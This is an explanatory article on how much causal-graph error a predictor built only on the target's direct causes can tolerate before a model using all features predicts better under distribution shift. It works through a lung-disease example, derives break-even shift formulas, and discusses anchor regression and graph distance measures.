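# How much causal-graph error a causal-feature predictor can tolerate before a model using all features predicts better

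## What are a parent-only predictor and a graph error?

Statistical models that predict well on the data they came from often do worse at another hospital, in another country, or a few years later. One proposed remedy is to give the model only the direct causes of whatever it predicts, because the way causes produce an effect tends to stay the same while other associations change. These direct causes are identified from a causal graph, a diagram of which variable affects which. The experts and algorithms that draw such graphs make mistakes, and with enough mistakes, a model that uses every available feature predicts better. How many mistakes that takes depends on what kind they are and on how much the new data differ from the old.

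### A small medical example

Take the severity of a chronic lung disease, Y. Suppose it has exactly two direct causes, dust at work (D) and smoking (S). The disease produces a cough (C), and people who cough use cough medicine (M). As equations:

$$Y = D + S + \varepsilon, \qquad C = Y + \eta, \qquad M = C + \zeta$$

Here D, S and the three noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. (The numbers are invented, so that the arithmetic stays easy.)

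A set of equations like this, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise, is called a structural causal model. It can be drawn as a directed graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are D → Y, S → Y, Y → C and C → M. D and S are the parents of Y, C is its child, and M is a more distant descendant. In the usual theory, the graph has no loops, so no variable can be its own ancestor. A feature that the target causes, such as the cough, is called anti-causal.

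A domain is a population with one joint distribution of features and target, such as the patients of one hospital. Distribution shift means that the test domain has a different joint distribution from the training domain. A structural causal model can represent the source of this difference as an intervention, which replaces one or more of the model's equations and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a second hospital uses a different questionnaire, which adds δ to every cough score. Its cough equation is C = Y + δ + η, and its other equations are the same as the first hospital's. The shift strength is δ, measured in standard deviations of the cough noise η.

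Suppose we fit two models by least squares on plenty of data from the first hospital. The parent-only predictor uses only the features that the graph lists as parents of the target. Its prediction is D + S, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of ε. The all-feature predictor uses every available feature. Its prediction is 0.5(D + S) + 0.5C, and its mean squared error is 0.5. It puts no weight on medicine use, which adds nothing once the cough score is included. The all-feature predictor has a lower error at this hospital because the cough score carries information about ε that the causes do not.

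### Why the direct causes should carry over

The second hospital can differ from the first in any way except how the disease arises. For example, it may have more smokers or cleaner workplaces. Among patients with given values of D and S, the severity is still D + S plus the same noise.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states this in general form. The target is a function f of its parents and a noise term independent of them. Both f and the noise distribution are the same in every domain, while the distribution of the features may change freely. The distribution of the target given its parents is therefore the same in every domain, because it depends only on f and the noise distribution. Bühlmann traces this observation back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*,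 list invariance, autonomy and modularity as names for it.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the measured features include all the target's parents. Zuo and Wang (2026) show in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that the guarantee can fail when a cause is unmeasured. The second is that the target's own mechanism is the same in the test domain. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) stress in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that nobody can check this on training data. With several training domains, one can test whether the relationship held across them, but one must assume that it holds in the next. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any nontrivial guarantee about an unseen domain is possible without a similar assumption.

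Features other than the parents can also have this property. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a skin-cancer example in which two patient populations differ in skin tone. That difference shifts one symptom but perhaps not another, and a model can safely keep a symptom that has not shifted. It can also keep the cough if both hospitals use the same questionnaire.

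*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) proves exactly how the best stable feature set depends on which variables shift. The set always contains the target's parents and is contained in its Markov blanket, which consists of the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Given the blanket, all remaining features are redundant. The best set is the whole blanket if nothing shifts, and only the parents if every variable other than the target may shift.

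### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the result that gives the parent-only predictor its appeal. For a linear causal model with features X,

$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_b \, \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \, \mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big]$$

where 𝓕 contains every intervention, however strong, on any subset of the features. In words: the causal coefficients minimise the largest error over all those domains.

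The lung example shows why. If a predictor gives the cough score any nonzero weight c, the second questionnaire adds c²δ² to its error, which grows without limit as δ grows. If it gives smoking a weight of 0.9 when the true coefficient is 1, the resulting error can be arbitrarily large in a population of sufficiently heavy smokers. The error stays at 1 in every domain only if the predictor gives each cause a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of zero.

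This guarantee concerns only the maximum error over a very large family of domains, most of which will never arise in practice, and it does not imply the lowest error in any one of them. At the first hospital, the causal coefficients cannot beat least squares on all features, because least squares by definition minimises the squared error there. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same point and add that exact invariance is too conservative a goal in practice, because real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large. Christiansen and colleagues point out that other linear predictors can have the smallest worst-case error once interventions have a bounded size. Kostin and colleagues describe an invariant model's error in the new domain as bounded, though not necessarily low. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested sixteen real prediction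 tasks and found that models using all features predicted better on all sixteen.

### In-distribution cost, break-even shift and shift gap

The in-distribution gap is the parent-only predictor's error minus the all-feature predictor's error on data like the training data. In the lung example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

At the second hospital, the parent-only predictor still has an error of 1. The all-feature predictor gives half its weight to a cough score that is now too high by δ, so its error is 0.5 + δ²/4. The break-even shift is the shift strength at which the two predictors have equal test error, which here is δ = √2, or about 1.41. Below it, the all-feature predictor is better even though a relationship it relies on has changed.

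The break-even point depends on the kind of shift. If the hospitals differ only in how much their patients smoke, the all-feature predictor's error stays at 0.5 however large the difference, because the relationship between the cough and the disease hasn't changed. The parent-only predictor's error stays at 1, so there is no break-even point.

A fourth quantity, the shift gap, appears often in benchmark work and is easy to misread. Nastl and Hardt define it as accuracy in the test domain minus accuracy in the training domain, so a gap near zero means that the model lost little accuracy between domains. A model can have a worse gap and still predict better. This happens to the all-feature predictor when δ = 1, where its error rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the parent-only predictor's error stays the same.

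### Kinds of graph error

All of this assumes that the graph is correct. In practice, an analyst has to decide which way each arrow points, and the evidence may not settle it. For a diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt count education and former smoking as causes and hypertension as an effect. They call obesity only "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also add weight. An analyst who must draw a single arrow between obesity and diabetes may well draw it backwards.

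The parent-only predictor takes only one thing from the graph, namely which arrows point into the target. Peng, Zhang and Mitra (2024), in *Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits*, prove that any loop-free graph splits uniquely into pieces, each made of one variable and its incoming arrows. Only the target's own piece matters here. The table gives the consequences in the lung example, after refitting on the first hospital's data with the features that each faulty graph selects. (For the third row, add a sixth variable, occupation, which affects dust exposure and nothing else directly.)

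| Graph | Features used | Error, first hospital | Error, cough scores shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | D, S | 1 | 1 |
| C → M reversed | D, S | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation → Y added | D, S, occupation | 1 | 1 |
| S → Y missing | D | 2 | 2 |
| S → Y reversed | D | 2 | 2 |
| Y → C reversed | D, S, C | 0.5 | 2.75 |

A missing parent is a true direct cause that the graph fails to connect to the target. Leaving out smoking adds the variance that smoking contributed, here 1, to the model's error, and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. If average smoking is higher by 3 at the second hospital, the dust-only model's error rises to 11, while the all-feature predictor's stays at 0.5.

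A false parent is a feature that the graph wrongly lists as a direct cause, and the damage depends on the feature's true place in the graph. Occupation is irrelevant once dust and smoking are in the model, so its fitted weight goes to zero with enough data, and in a small sample it adds only some noise to the fit. This holds as long as all the true parents are included. If dust is left out, occupation starts to act as a proxy for it. The cough, by contrast, gets real weight as a false parent, and the predictor's error then grows with any shift in the cough. Including the cough also lowers the error at the first hospital, so a check on data from there would favour the wrong graph.

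A reversed edge can do either kind of harm. Reversing S → Y omits the parent S, and reversing Y → C makes the symptom C a false parent.

Adding arrows to an otherwise correct graph can never produce the harmful kind of false parent, a symptom of Y. If the graph already has Y → C, adding C → Y would make a loop, so a symptom can enter the parent set only if the graph has also lost or reversed a true arrow somewhere. This fits a result in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) that a graph with every true arrow and any number of extra ones still gives the right intervention effects, given enough data. It also fits the experiments in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a method for attributing a model's output to its inputs along a causal graph. Removing or reversing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the arrows degraded the attributions, whereas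 adding spurious arrows did little harm. These experiments are only a parallel, because they never removed a true arrow when adding a false one, and attribution is a different task from prediction under shift.

Missing parents can be more or less harmful than false ones, depending on the setting. Peng and colleagues find that missing edges are more damaging in causal bandits, where an agent chooses interventions to earn a reward. In the lung example, the answer depends on the size of the shift. When cough scores are off by 2, the reversed symptom produces a smaller error than the missing cause (1.5 against 2), but when they are off by 3, it produces a larger one.

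### Why counting wrong edges misleads

Research on learning graphs from data commonly scores a graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs from the true graph. An added, missing or reversed arrow counts as one. The measure is still in everyday use; *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) presents its main results in it. As a guide to the parent-only predictor it is poor. Compare two wrong graphs of the lung disease:

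$$G_1: \; D \to Y, \quad S \to Y, \quad Y \to C, \quad M \to C$$

$$G_2: \; D \to Y, \quad S \to Y, \quad C \to Y, \quad C \to M$$

G₁ and G₂ each have one reversed arrow, so each is at distance 1 from the correct graph. G₁ gives the same predictor as the correct graph, but G₂ gives the same predictor as using all features, since medicine use had no weight anyway. Using G₂ therefore has no benefit over using no graph.

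The count can also be large when the errors do no harm. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) compares a true graph with no arrows to a guess with every possible arrow. For five variables the distance is 10, the maximum, yet no causal effect inferred from the guess is wrong. The errors wouldn't hurt a parent-only predictor either, because every false parent would be irrelevant.

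Peters and Bühlmann propose a graph distance that reflects what the graph is used for, as does *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025). Peters and Bühlmann count the pairs of variables for which the graph gives a wrong intervention effect. In their five-variable example, two graphs that are each at Hamming distance 1 from the true graph score 0 and 8. Their measure is clearly better for estimating effects, but it doesn't distinguish G₁ from G₂. Both get 5 wrong effects out of 20, because the measure scores effects between all pairs of variables, while the predictor has only one target. The simplest remedy is to compare the target's parent sets directly, listing the true parents that are absent and the false ones that are present, and checking whether each false parent is a descendant of the target.

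### Tolerance

Tolerance is the largest number of graph errors of a given kind at which the parent-only predictor still does no worse out of domain than the all-feature predictor. For example, when cough scores shift by 3, the all-feature predictor's error is 2.75. The parent-only predictor's error is 2 with one parent missing and 3 with both missing, when it can only predict the average severity. The tolerance is therefore one missing parent. At a shift of 2, the all-feature error is 1.5, which is lower than the parent-only error with one parent missing, so the tolerance is zero. At shifts below 1.41, the parent-only predictor does worse even with the correct graph, so the tolerance is undefined.

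Ties count as tolerated because the definition uses "no worse". This matters for false parents because, under G₂, the two predictors are the same model and so tie at every shift.

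## With a correct graph, how strong must the shift be?

In the lung example, the parent-only predictor predicts better than the all-feature predictor once cough scores shift by more than 1.41. This threshold applies to a disease with one symptom and noise variances of 1. A general formula for several symptoms and any variances shows what raises or lowers the break-even shift.

### Deriving the break-even shift

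Let G be the sum of the target's parents, and let the target have m children, such as m symptoms of a disease:

$$Y = G + \varepsilon, \qquad C_j = Y + \eta_j \quad (j = 1, \dots, m)$$

The noise ε has variance σ², each η has variance τ², and the noise terms are independent of each other and of the parents. In the test domain, the mean of every child shifts by δ and nothing else changes. Both predictors are least-squares fits to unlimited training data.

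The parent-only predictor is G. Its error is σ² in both domains.

The all-feature predictor can do better by using the children to estimate ε. Since they are equally informative, only their average C̄ matters. Subtracting G from it leaves ε plus the average of the children's noise, which has variance τ²/m. This is a noisy measurement of ε, and least squares multiplies it by

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2/m} = \frac{m\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + m\sigma^2}$$

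The prediction is therefore G + w(C̄ − G), or (1 − w)G + wC̄, so w is the total weight on the children. The residual is (1 − w)ε minus w times the average child noise. Its variance is (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²/m, which simplifies to σ²(1 − w).

In the test domain C̄ is too high by δ, so every prediction is too high by wδ. The rest of the error still has mean zero, and the squares add:

$$\text{error}_{\text{all}}(\delta) = \sigma^2(1-w) + w^2\delta^2$$

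The parent-only predictor wins when this exceeds σ², which happens when w²δ² is greater than σ²w. Dividing by w² gives

$$\delta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{w} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the average of the child variables among people with the same values of the parent variables. The break-even shift is therefore one standard deviation of the part of that average that the parent variables don't explain. An analyst can estimate it from training data alone by regressing the average on the parent variables and taking the standard deviation of the residuals.

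With σ² = τ² = 1 and m = 1, the formula gives δ² = 2, the break-even point in the lung example. Cough scores in that example have an overall standard deviation of 2, so the second hospital's scores have to be off by about 0.7 standard deviations to reach break-even.

Kostin and colleagues work through an example in which the target has two parents and two children with unit noise, and only one child shifts, by t. They give an error of 1 for the parent-only model and 1/3 + t²/9 for the all-feature model. The derivation above gives the same errors, since w is 2/3, each child gets a weight of 1/3, and a shift of t in one child moves the prediction by t/3. The parent-only model predicts better only when t² > 6, or t > 2.45. If both children shifted by t, it would predict better when t > 1.22.

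In the example, a model using the parents and the unshifted child predicts better than one using the parents alone. Its error is ½ at every t, and it overtakes the all-feature model at t = 1.22. Knowing which child is stable therefore halves the shift needed for causal knowledge to give better predictions than using all features.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that this pattern holds generally for linear causal models without hidden common causes when shifts are additive. Apart from exceptional parameter values, the error of a feature set either stays constant or grows with the square of the shift. If the all-feature predictor's error grows, there must be a break-even point.

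### Why a larger in-distribution cost can mean a smaller break-even shift

In this model, the parent-only predictor's error on familiar data is σ²w higher than that of the all-features predictor. When the children are more informative, a weaker shift is enough to make the parent-only predictor better. This is because the all-features predictor gives informative children a larger weight w, and the error that a shift adds grows with w², while the parent-only predictor's extra error on familiar data grows only in proportion to w. The table shows the result for one child, with σ = 1.

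| Child's noise τ | Weight w | In-distribution cost | Break-even δ | Break-even in units of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 10.05 |

As the child becomes more precise, the break-even shift gets smaller in absolute units but larger relative to the child's noise. The relevant unit depends on the source of the shift. If a hospital changes its scoring rules, the shift may be several points however precise the scores are, so the absolute column applies. The last column applies when a laboratory instrument drifts by an amount comparable to its measurement noise, and the all-feature predictor is then hard to outperform.

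Adding children lowers the break-even shift in both units. With τ = 1, going from one child to ten raises w from 0.5 to 0.91 and lowers the break-even shift from 1.41 to 1.05. The break-even shift never drops below σ, however many children there are. It rises with anything that increases only the parent-only model's error, such as a parent missing from the graph.

All this supposes that the children move together, as they might when a hospital adopts a new coding system for all symptoms at once. If half of them move up by δ and the other half move down by δ, the errors cancel and the all-feature predictor loses nothing. If each child moves independently, by a random amount with mean zero and variance δ², the average child moves much less than any one of them. The break-even condition is then

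$$\delta^2 = m\sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

With ten children of the target and unit noise, the causal predictor does better once the typical shift in each child exceeds 3.32 if the children shift separately, or 1.05 if they shift together. A model that relies on many children is therefore quite robust to separate shifts but fragile to a common one.

Extra noise in a child raises the all-feature error just as a shift in its mean does. If the variance of the cough noise rises by v, the error rises by w²v, so v takes the place of δ². In the lung example, the two models break even at v = 2, which triples the noise variance. Zuo and Wang derive a similar threshold for a noisy proxy when one of the causes is unmeasured.

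### When an association weakens: the one-half rule

A shift can also change how strongly a feature is associated with the target. Take a feature Z with mean zero, uncorrelated with the other features, whose regression coefficient is b in training and sb in the test domain. So s = 1 means that the association has not changed, and s = 0 means that it has disappeared. A model that keeps Z still uses the coefficient b, so its prediction is off by (1 − s)bZ. A model without Z is off by sbZ. Their extra errors are

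$$\text{keep: } (1-s)^2\, b^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Z), \qquad \text{drop: } s^2\, b^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

Dropping Z improves prediction only when s² < (1 − s)², that is, when s is below one half. The coefficient and the variance affect how much dropping Z helps or hurts, but they cancel in this comparison, so the threshold is the same for weak and strong predictors.

A model predicts better with an association than without it as long as the association loses less than half its strength in the shift. If the association keeps 80 per cent of its strength (s = 0.8), using it adds 0.04 to the squared error, in units of b²Var(Z), and leaving it out adds 0.64. If the association disappears (s = 0), the figures are 1 and 0. If it reverses completely (s = −1), they are 4 and 1.

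If Z is correlated with the other features, the rule applies to the part of Z that they do not predict. For the cough, this part is C − D − S, and its coefficient at the first hospital is ½. Adding noise of variance v reduces the best coefficient to 1/(2 + v), which is half its old value when v = 2, the same break-even point as before.

### Predictors between the two extremes

A predictor can also give the cough partial weight. Suppose an analyst knows that cough scores at the new hospital will be off by δ, but not in which direction. (An analyst who also knew the direction could subtract the shift.) A predictor with weight c on the cough and 1 − c on the sum of the causes has an error of (1 − c)² + c²(1 + δ²), which is smallest when c = 1/(2 + δ²).

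At the break-even shift, δ² = 2, this gives c = ¼ and an error of 0.75, whereas the parent-only and all-feature predictors both have an error of 1. At δ = 3, the best weight on the cough is still 1/11, but using it reduces the parent-only error by only 9 per cent. In this example, the parent-only predictor is never the best choice for a shift of known finite size, though it is a safe choice when the size is unknown.

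Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds such intermediate predictors from data. It needs an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that accounts for differences within the training data, such as the hospital a patient attended. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains, written Π_A below, and the remainder. It then weights the first part by a number γ:

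$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - \Pi_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\Pi_A (Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

At γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, it increasingly penalises predictions that are systematically too high at some hospitals and too low at others. In the limit, it becomes instrumental-variables regression, a standard way of estimating causal effects. This limit gives the causal solution if the anchor affects the target only through the features.

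Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the quantity being minimised equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts go in the same directions as the differences between the training hospitals and are up to √γ times as large, so choosing γ means choosing how strong a shift to prepare for.

In their worked example, a hidden variable H affects both a feature and the target:

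$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other terms are standard normal. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. Working out the errors from these equations, when X shifts by t, gives:

| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
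|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Least squares has lower error than the causal coefficient for shifts up to t = 2, and anchor regression has lower error than the causal coefficient up to t = 3.46. At t = 1.8, the shift Rothenhäusler and colleagues use for illustration, the causal coefficient has the highest error of the three.

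Varied training data help even without anchor regression. Suppose the training set pools many hospitals whose cough scores already differ from each other with variance δ₀². Ordinary least squares then puts less weight on the cough to begin with, and for a single child the break-even condition becomes

$$\delta^2 = \sigma^2 + \tau^2 + 2\delta_0^2$$

Setting δ₀ = 1 in the lung example raises the break-even shift from 1.41 to 2. A parent-only predictor is therefore less useful when the all-feature model has trained on domains that already vary in the relevant way.

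*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. One task was to predict levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead at hospitals absent from the training data. Setting γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by roughly 1 to 3 per cent at the hospitals where it helped. For a version based on decision trees, the largest reduction was about 3 per cent, at a Chinese children's hospital.

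The percentages look small, so Londschien and colleagues also asked how many local patients a model trained only at the target hospital would need to do equally well. For several databases, using the best γ roughly doubled that number. These results suggest that partial protection against shifts can improve on plain least squares in real data. They don't measure how well a parent-only predictor would do, because neither version of the method requires a causal graph.

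Choosing γ proved difficult. Cross-validation that leaves out one database at a time usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for hospitals like those in the training set but too low for the most dissimilar ones. Choosing between parents and all features is difficult for the same reason. The break-even point depends on how much the next hospital will differ, and the training data can only be used to measure how much hospitals have differed so far.

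### When the causal predictor is worst-case optimal

The break-even shift comes from comparing two predictors in a single test domain. Christiansen and colleagues ask which predictor has the smallest worst-case error over a set of domains, and their answer depends on the kind of shift as well as its strength.

They consider a hidden variable that affects both the features and the target. A symptom fits this framework if one treats the target's noise ε as the hidden variable, since ε affects the disease directly and the cough through the disease. A shift is confounding-preserving if the hidden variable still affects the features as before, as with the second hospital's questionnaire. A shift is confounding-removing if it makes the features independent of the hidden variable, as would happen at a hospital where staff filled in the cough field at random.

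The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error if the set of possible test domains includes even one shift that removes confounding, however weak. For example, if the random cough scores have the same mean and variance as the genuine ones, comparing averages would not reveal the shift, but the all-feature predictor's error would be 2.5, compared with 1 for the predictor that uses only the parents. This case corresponds to s = 0 in the one-half rule.

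When shifts preserve confounding, their strength matters again. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, among linear predictors, only the causal one minimizes worst-case error if the shifts can make the features vary without limit in every direction. Any predictor that does better under bounded shifts must stay fairly close to the causal one, with a mean squared difference between their predictions of at most four times the variance of the target's noise.

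A non-causal predictor keeps its advantage only if the analyst has judged the range of shifts correctly. The compromise above, with a weight of ¼ on the cough, is optimal for shifts of up to 1.41. Its error is 0.625 + δ²/16, so it beats the parent-only predictor up to a shift of 2.45 and does worse beyond that, which leaves a fair margin for misjudgement in this example.

There need not be any such margin. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of linear models that produce identical training data but differ in how the hidden variable behaves under intervention. For any coefficient other than the causal one, some model in the family makes its worst-case error exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large amount, even though the interventions come from a bounded set. This is a strong argument for the causal predictor when an analyst can't say anything about how the new domain will differ.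 The argument is much weaker if the analyst can put even a rough bound on a simple shift in means.

### Shifts elsewhere in the graph

So far the shift has affected only the children. The disease itself could also become more severe by t, for reasons unrelated to dust or smoking. The parent-only prediction reflects none of this increase, so its error rises to 1 + t². Cough scores rise with the disease, so the all-feature prediction reflects half of the increase, and its error is 0.5 + t²/4. The all-feature predictor is therefore better at every t. The worst-case guarantee does not cover this case, because the target's own mechanism has changed.

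A shift in a hidden common cause can have a similar effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares no matter how far the hidden variable H moves. If H shifts by t in the equations for X and Y above, the causal coefficient's error grows by 4t² and the least-squares error by only 1.78t², because least squares partly accounts for H through X.

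Nastl and Hardt ran a synthetic experiment covering all these cases. Their graph contains a target, a causal feature, an anti-causal feature, a spurious feature, and a confounder for each feature. They generated the data with randomly drawn linear equations or random neural networks, adding standard normal noise. The models classified whether the target was above zero, using the causal feature alone, the causal and anti-causal features, or all the features. They were trained on 1,000 samples and tested on 1,000 more after one of the seven variables was shifted by between 0 and 10, in steps of 0.1.

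Using all features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy except when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal feature. In that case, the causal model was more accurate. The formulas predict this pattern for shifts in the target, the causes and the effects.

The experiment measured accuracy, while the formulas use squared error, but the two measures can give similar thresholds. Suppose the lung predictors only classify patients as above or below average severity. Without a shift, the parent-only predictor is right for 80 per cent of patients and the all-feature predictor for 87 per cent. Their accuracies become equal when cough scores shift by about 1.4, almost exactly the shift at which their squared errors become equal. Nastl and Hardt tested shifts up to seven times that size.

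The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular threshold. Nastl and Hardt present the curves as example runs with randomly drawn mechanisms, and say only that the required shift is strong. The result for the spurious feature probably depends on which mechanisms were drawn. If a linear model gives such a feature any real weight, a large enough shift in it must favour the causal model, as with a symptom. The causal model had still not won at a shift of 10, which suggests that the spurious feature received little weight once the other features were in the model.

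## How many missing or false parents erase the advantage?

With a correct graph, the parent-only predictor does better than the all-features model once the shift passes the break-even point derived above. Missing or false parents move that point. The calculations below extend the same linear model to include these errors. Their numbers are invented for illustration, so the results are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for estimating how much graph error a real predictor could tolerate.

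### Missing parents

Suppose the target has eight independent parents, each contributing variance b² to it, and the graph misses r of them. To the parent-only predictor, the contributions of the missing parents are just more noise. Its error rises from σ² to σ² + rb², and it does so in both domains as long as the missing parents don't shift. The all-feature predictor doesn't use the graph, so its error is still σ²(1 − w) + w²δ². The parent-only predictor does no worse as long as rb² is at most w²δ² − σ²w, which gives the tolerance

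$$r^* = \frac{w^2\delta^2 - \sigma^2 w}{b^2}$$

rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of parents. If the numerator is negative, the parent-only predictor does worse even with the correct graph.

With σ² = τ² = 1, one symptom and b² = 0.25, the eight parents together contribute a variance of 2, as dust and smoking did in the lung example. The weight w is ½, and the formula reduces to r* = δ² − 2. The tolerance is therefore zero missing parents at δ = √2, two at δ = 2 and seven at δ = 3.

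The parent-only predictor can lose seven of its eight parents and still match the all-feature predictor, mostly because the all-feature predictor does so badly at that shift. Both then have an error of 2.75, only slightly better than the error of 3 from predicting the average severity for every patient, so neither is of much use.

The same equation can be solved for the shift instead:

$$\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \frac{r b^2}{w^2}$$

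| Missing parents | In-distribution cost | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 3.16 |

When the graph is missing a parent, a larger gap between the two models' in-distribution errors means a larger break-even shift, because the missing parent adds to the causal predictor's error without changing the all-feature predictor. With a correct graph, a larger gap meant a smaller break-even shift, because the gap came from more informative symptoms. An analyst therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether the break-even shift is small or large.

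The formula also multiplies the damage by 1/w². If the symptom is noisy, with τ = 2, w is 0.2 and the multiplier is 25. A single missing parent raises the break-even shift from 2.24 to 3.35, so at δ = 3 parent-only prediction can't tolerate any missing parents. Parent-only prediction most needs an accurate graph when the all-feature predictor puts little weight on the symptoms, because leaving them out gains little.

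### Missing and false parents cause different kinds of error

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, compare a model's prediction with the best possible prediction from all the features in the test domain. They split the difference into transfer bias, which arises because the chosen features now relate to the target differently than they did in training, and incomplete-information bias, which arises because the chosen features leave out something useful.

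In the linear model, each predictor has only one of the two biases. The all-feature predictor has a transfer bias with mean square w²δ², and the parent-only predictor has an incomplete-information bias with mean square σ²w + rb². The break-even shift is where these mean squares are equal.

A missing parent adds incomplete-information bias. If that parent doesn't shift, the added error can't exceed the variance it contributed to the target. A false parent that is actually an effect of the target, and whose relationship to the target has shifted, adds transfer bias, which has no upper limit. As Magliacane and colleagues point out, more training data doesn't reduce transfer bias, because the model has already learned the old relationship correctly.

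Wrongly listing one shifted symptom as a parent in an otherwise correct graph changes the error from 1 to 0.5 + δ²/4. Each missing parent raises the error by 0.25. One false symptom therefore raises the error as much as δ² − 2 missing parents, which is two at δ = 2 and seven at δ = 3. Below δ = 1.41, the false symptom lowers the error.

The relative harm of these errors depends on the task. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) reports that when the graph is used to choose interventions, missing and reversed arrows do irreversible damage, while extra arrows do little harm. The findings are compatible, because extra arrows alone can't turn a symptom into a false parent.

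The kind of error to expect depends partly on the method used to learn the graph. Invariant causal prediction looks for feature sets whose relationship with the target is the same in all training domains, and keeps only the features that belong to every such set. Kostin and colleagues note that every feature it keeps is a true parent if its assumptions hold, but that in practice it often keeps few or none. An analyst who uses it accepts missing parents to avoid false ones. In the linear model, that is a good choice at δ = 3 and a poor one at δ = 1.5, where a false symptom adds a quarter as much error as a missing parent.

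Magliacane and colleagues tested a similarly cautious method, which predicts only from features it can infer have no transfer bias and otherwise abstains. They simulated 200 random linear systems of three variables with hidden causes, and the method gave an answer in 121. As the formulas predict, its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the intervention, and when the test domain closely resembled the training domain, it had no advantage and seemed to do worse.

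The two methods performed about equally well on measurements from mice with single genes knocked out, but this is weak evidence either way because there were only about ten mice per gene.

### When the graph contains both kinds of error

Suppose now that the graph misses r parents and also lists s shifted children as parents. Write v = σ² + rb² for the variance that the remaining true parents leave unexplained. The derivation for the all-feature predictor carries over, with v in place of σ² and s in place of m:

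$$\text{error}(r, s) = \frac{v\tau^2}{\tau^2 + sv} + \left(\frac{sv}{\tau^2 + sv}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

The fraction in brackets is the model's total weight on the false parents. It grows with v, so each missing parent increases that weight.

With only one symptom (m = 1), listing it as a parent erases the whole advantage. If the model also includes all eight true parents, it is identical to the all-feature predictor. If it misses two of them, v is 1.5, the weight on the symptom rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the error at δ = 2 is 0.6 + 0.36 × 4 = 2.04. This is worse than the error of 1.5 for both the all-feature predictor and a model that misses the same two parents but leaves the symptom out.

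A partly wrong graph can be worse than no graph. In this example, the model built on it has a higher error than the model using all features at every shift, and even with no shift, where the errors are 0.6 and 0.5. Nobody would notice the problem from the higher error on familiar data, because a model built on the correct graph has an error of 1 there.

The outcome is less drastic if the target has several symptoms and the graph misplaces only some of them. The table gives results for four symptoms (m = 4) that all shift together, with the other numbers unchanged. The all-feature predictor's error is 2.76 at δ = 2 and 1.64 at δ = 1.5.

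| Shifted children listed as parents | Error at δ = 2, no parents missing | Missing parents tolerated at δ = 2 | Missing parents tolerated at δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 2, the first false parent lowers the tolerance only from 7 to 6, but the second lowers it to 2. A model with one false parent puts at least half its weight on a single shifted symptom, and a model with two false parents and no missing ones already puts 67 per cent on shifted symptoms. The all-feature predictor puts 80 per cent of its weight on four shifted symptoms, so the gap is much smaller with two false parents than with one.

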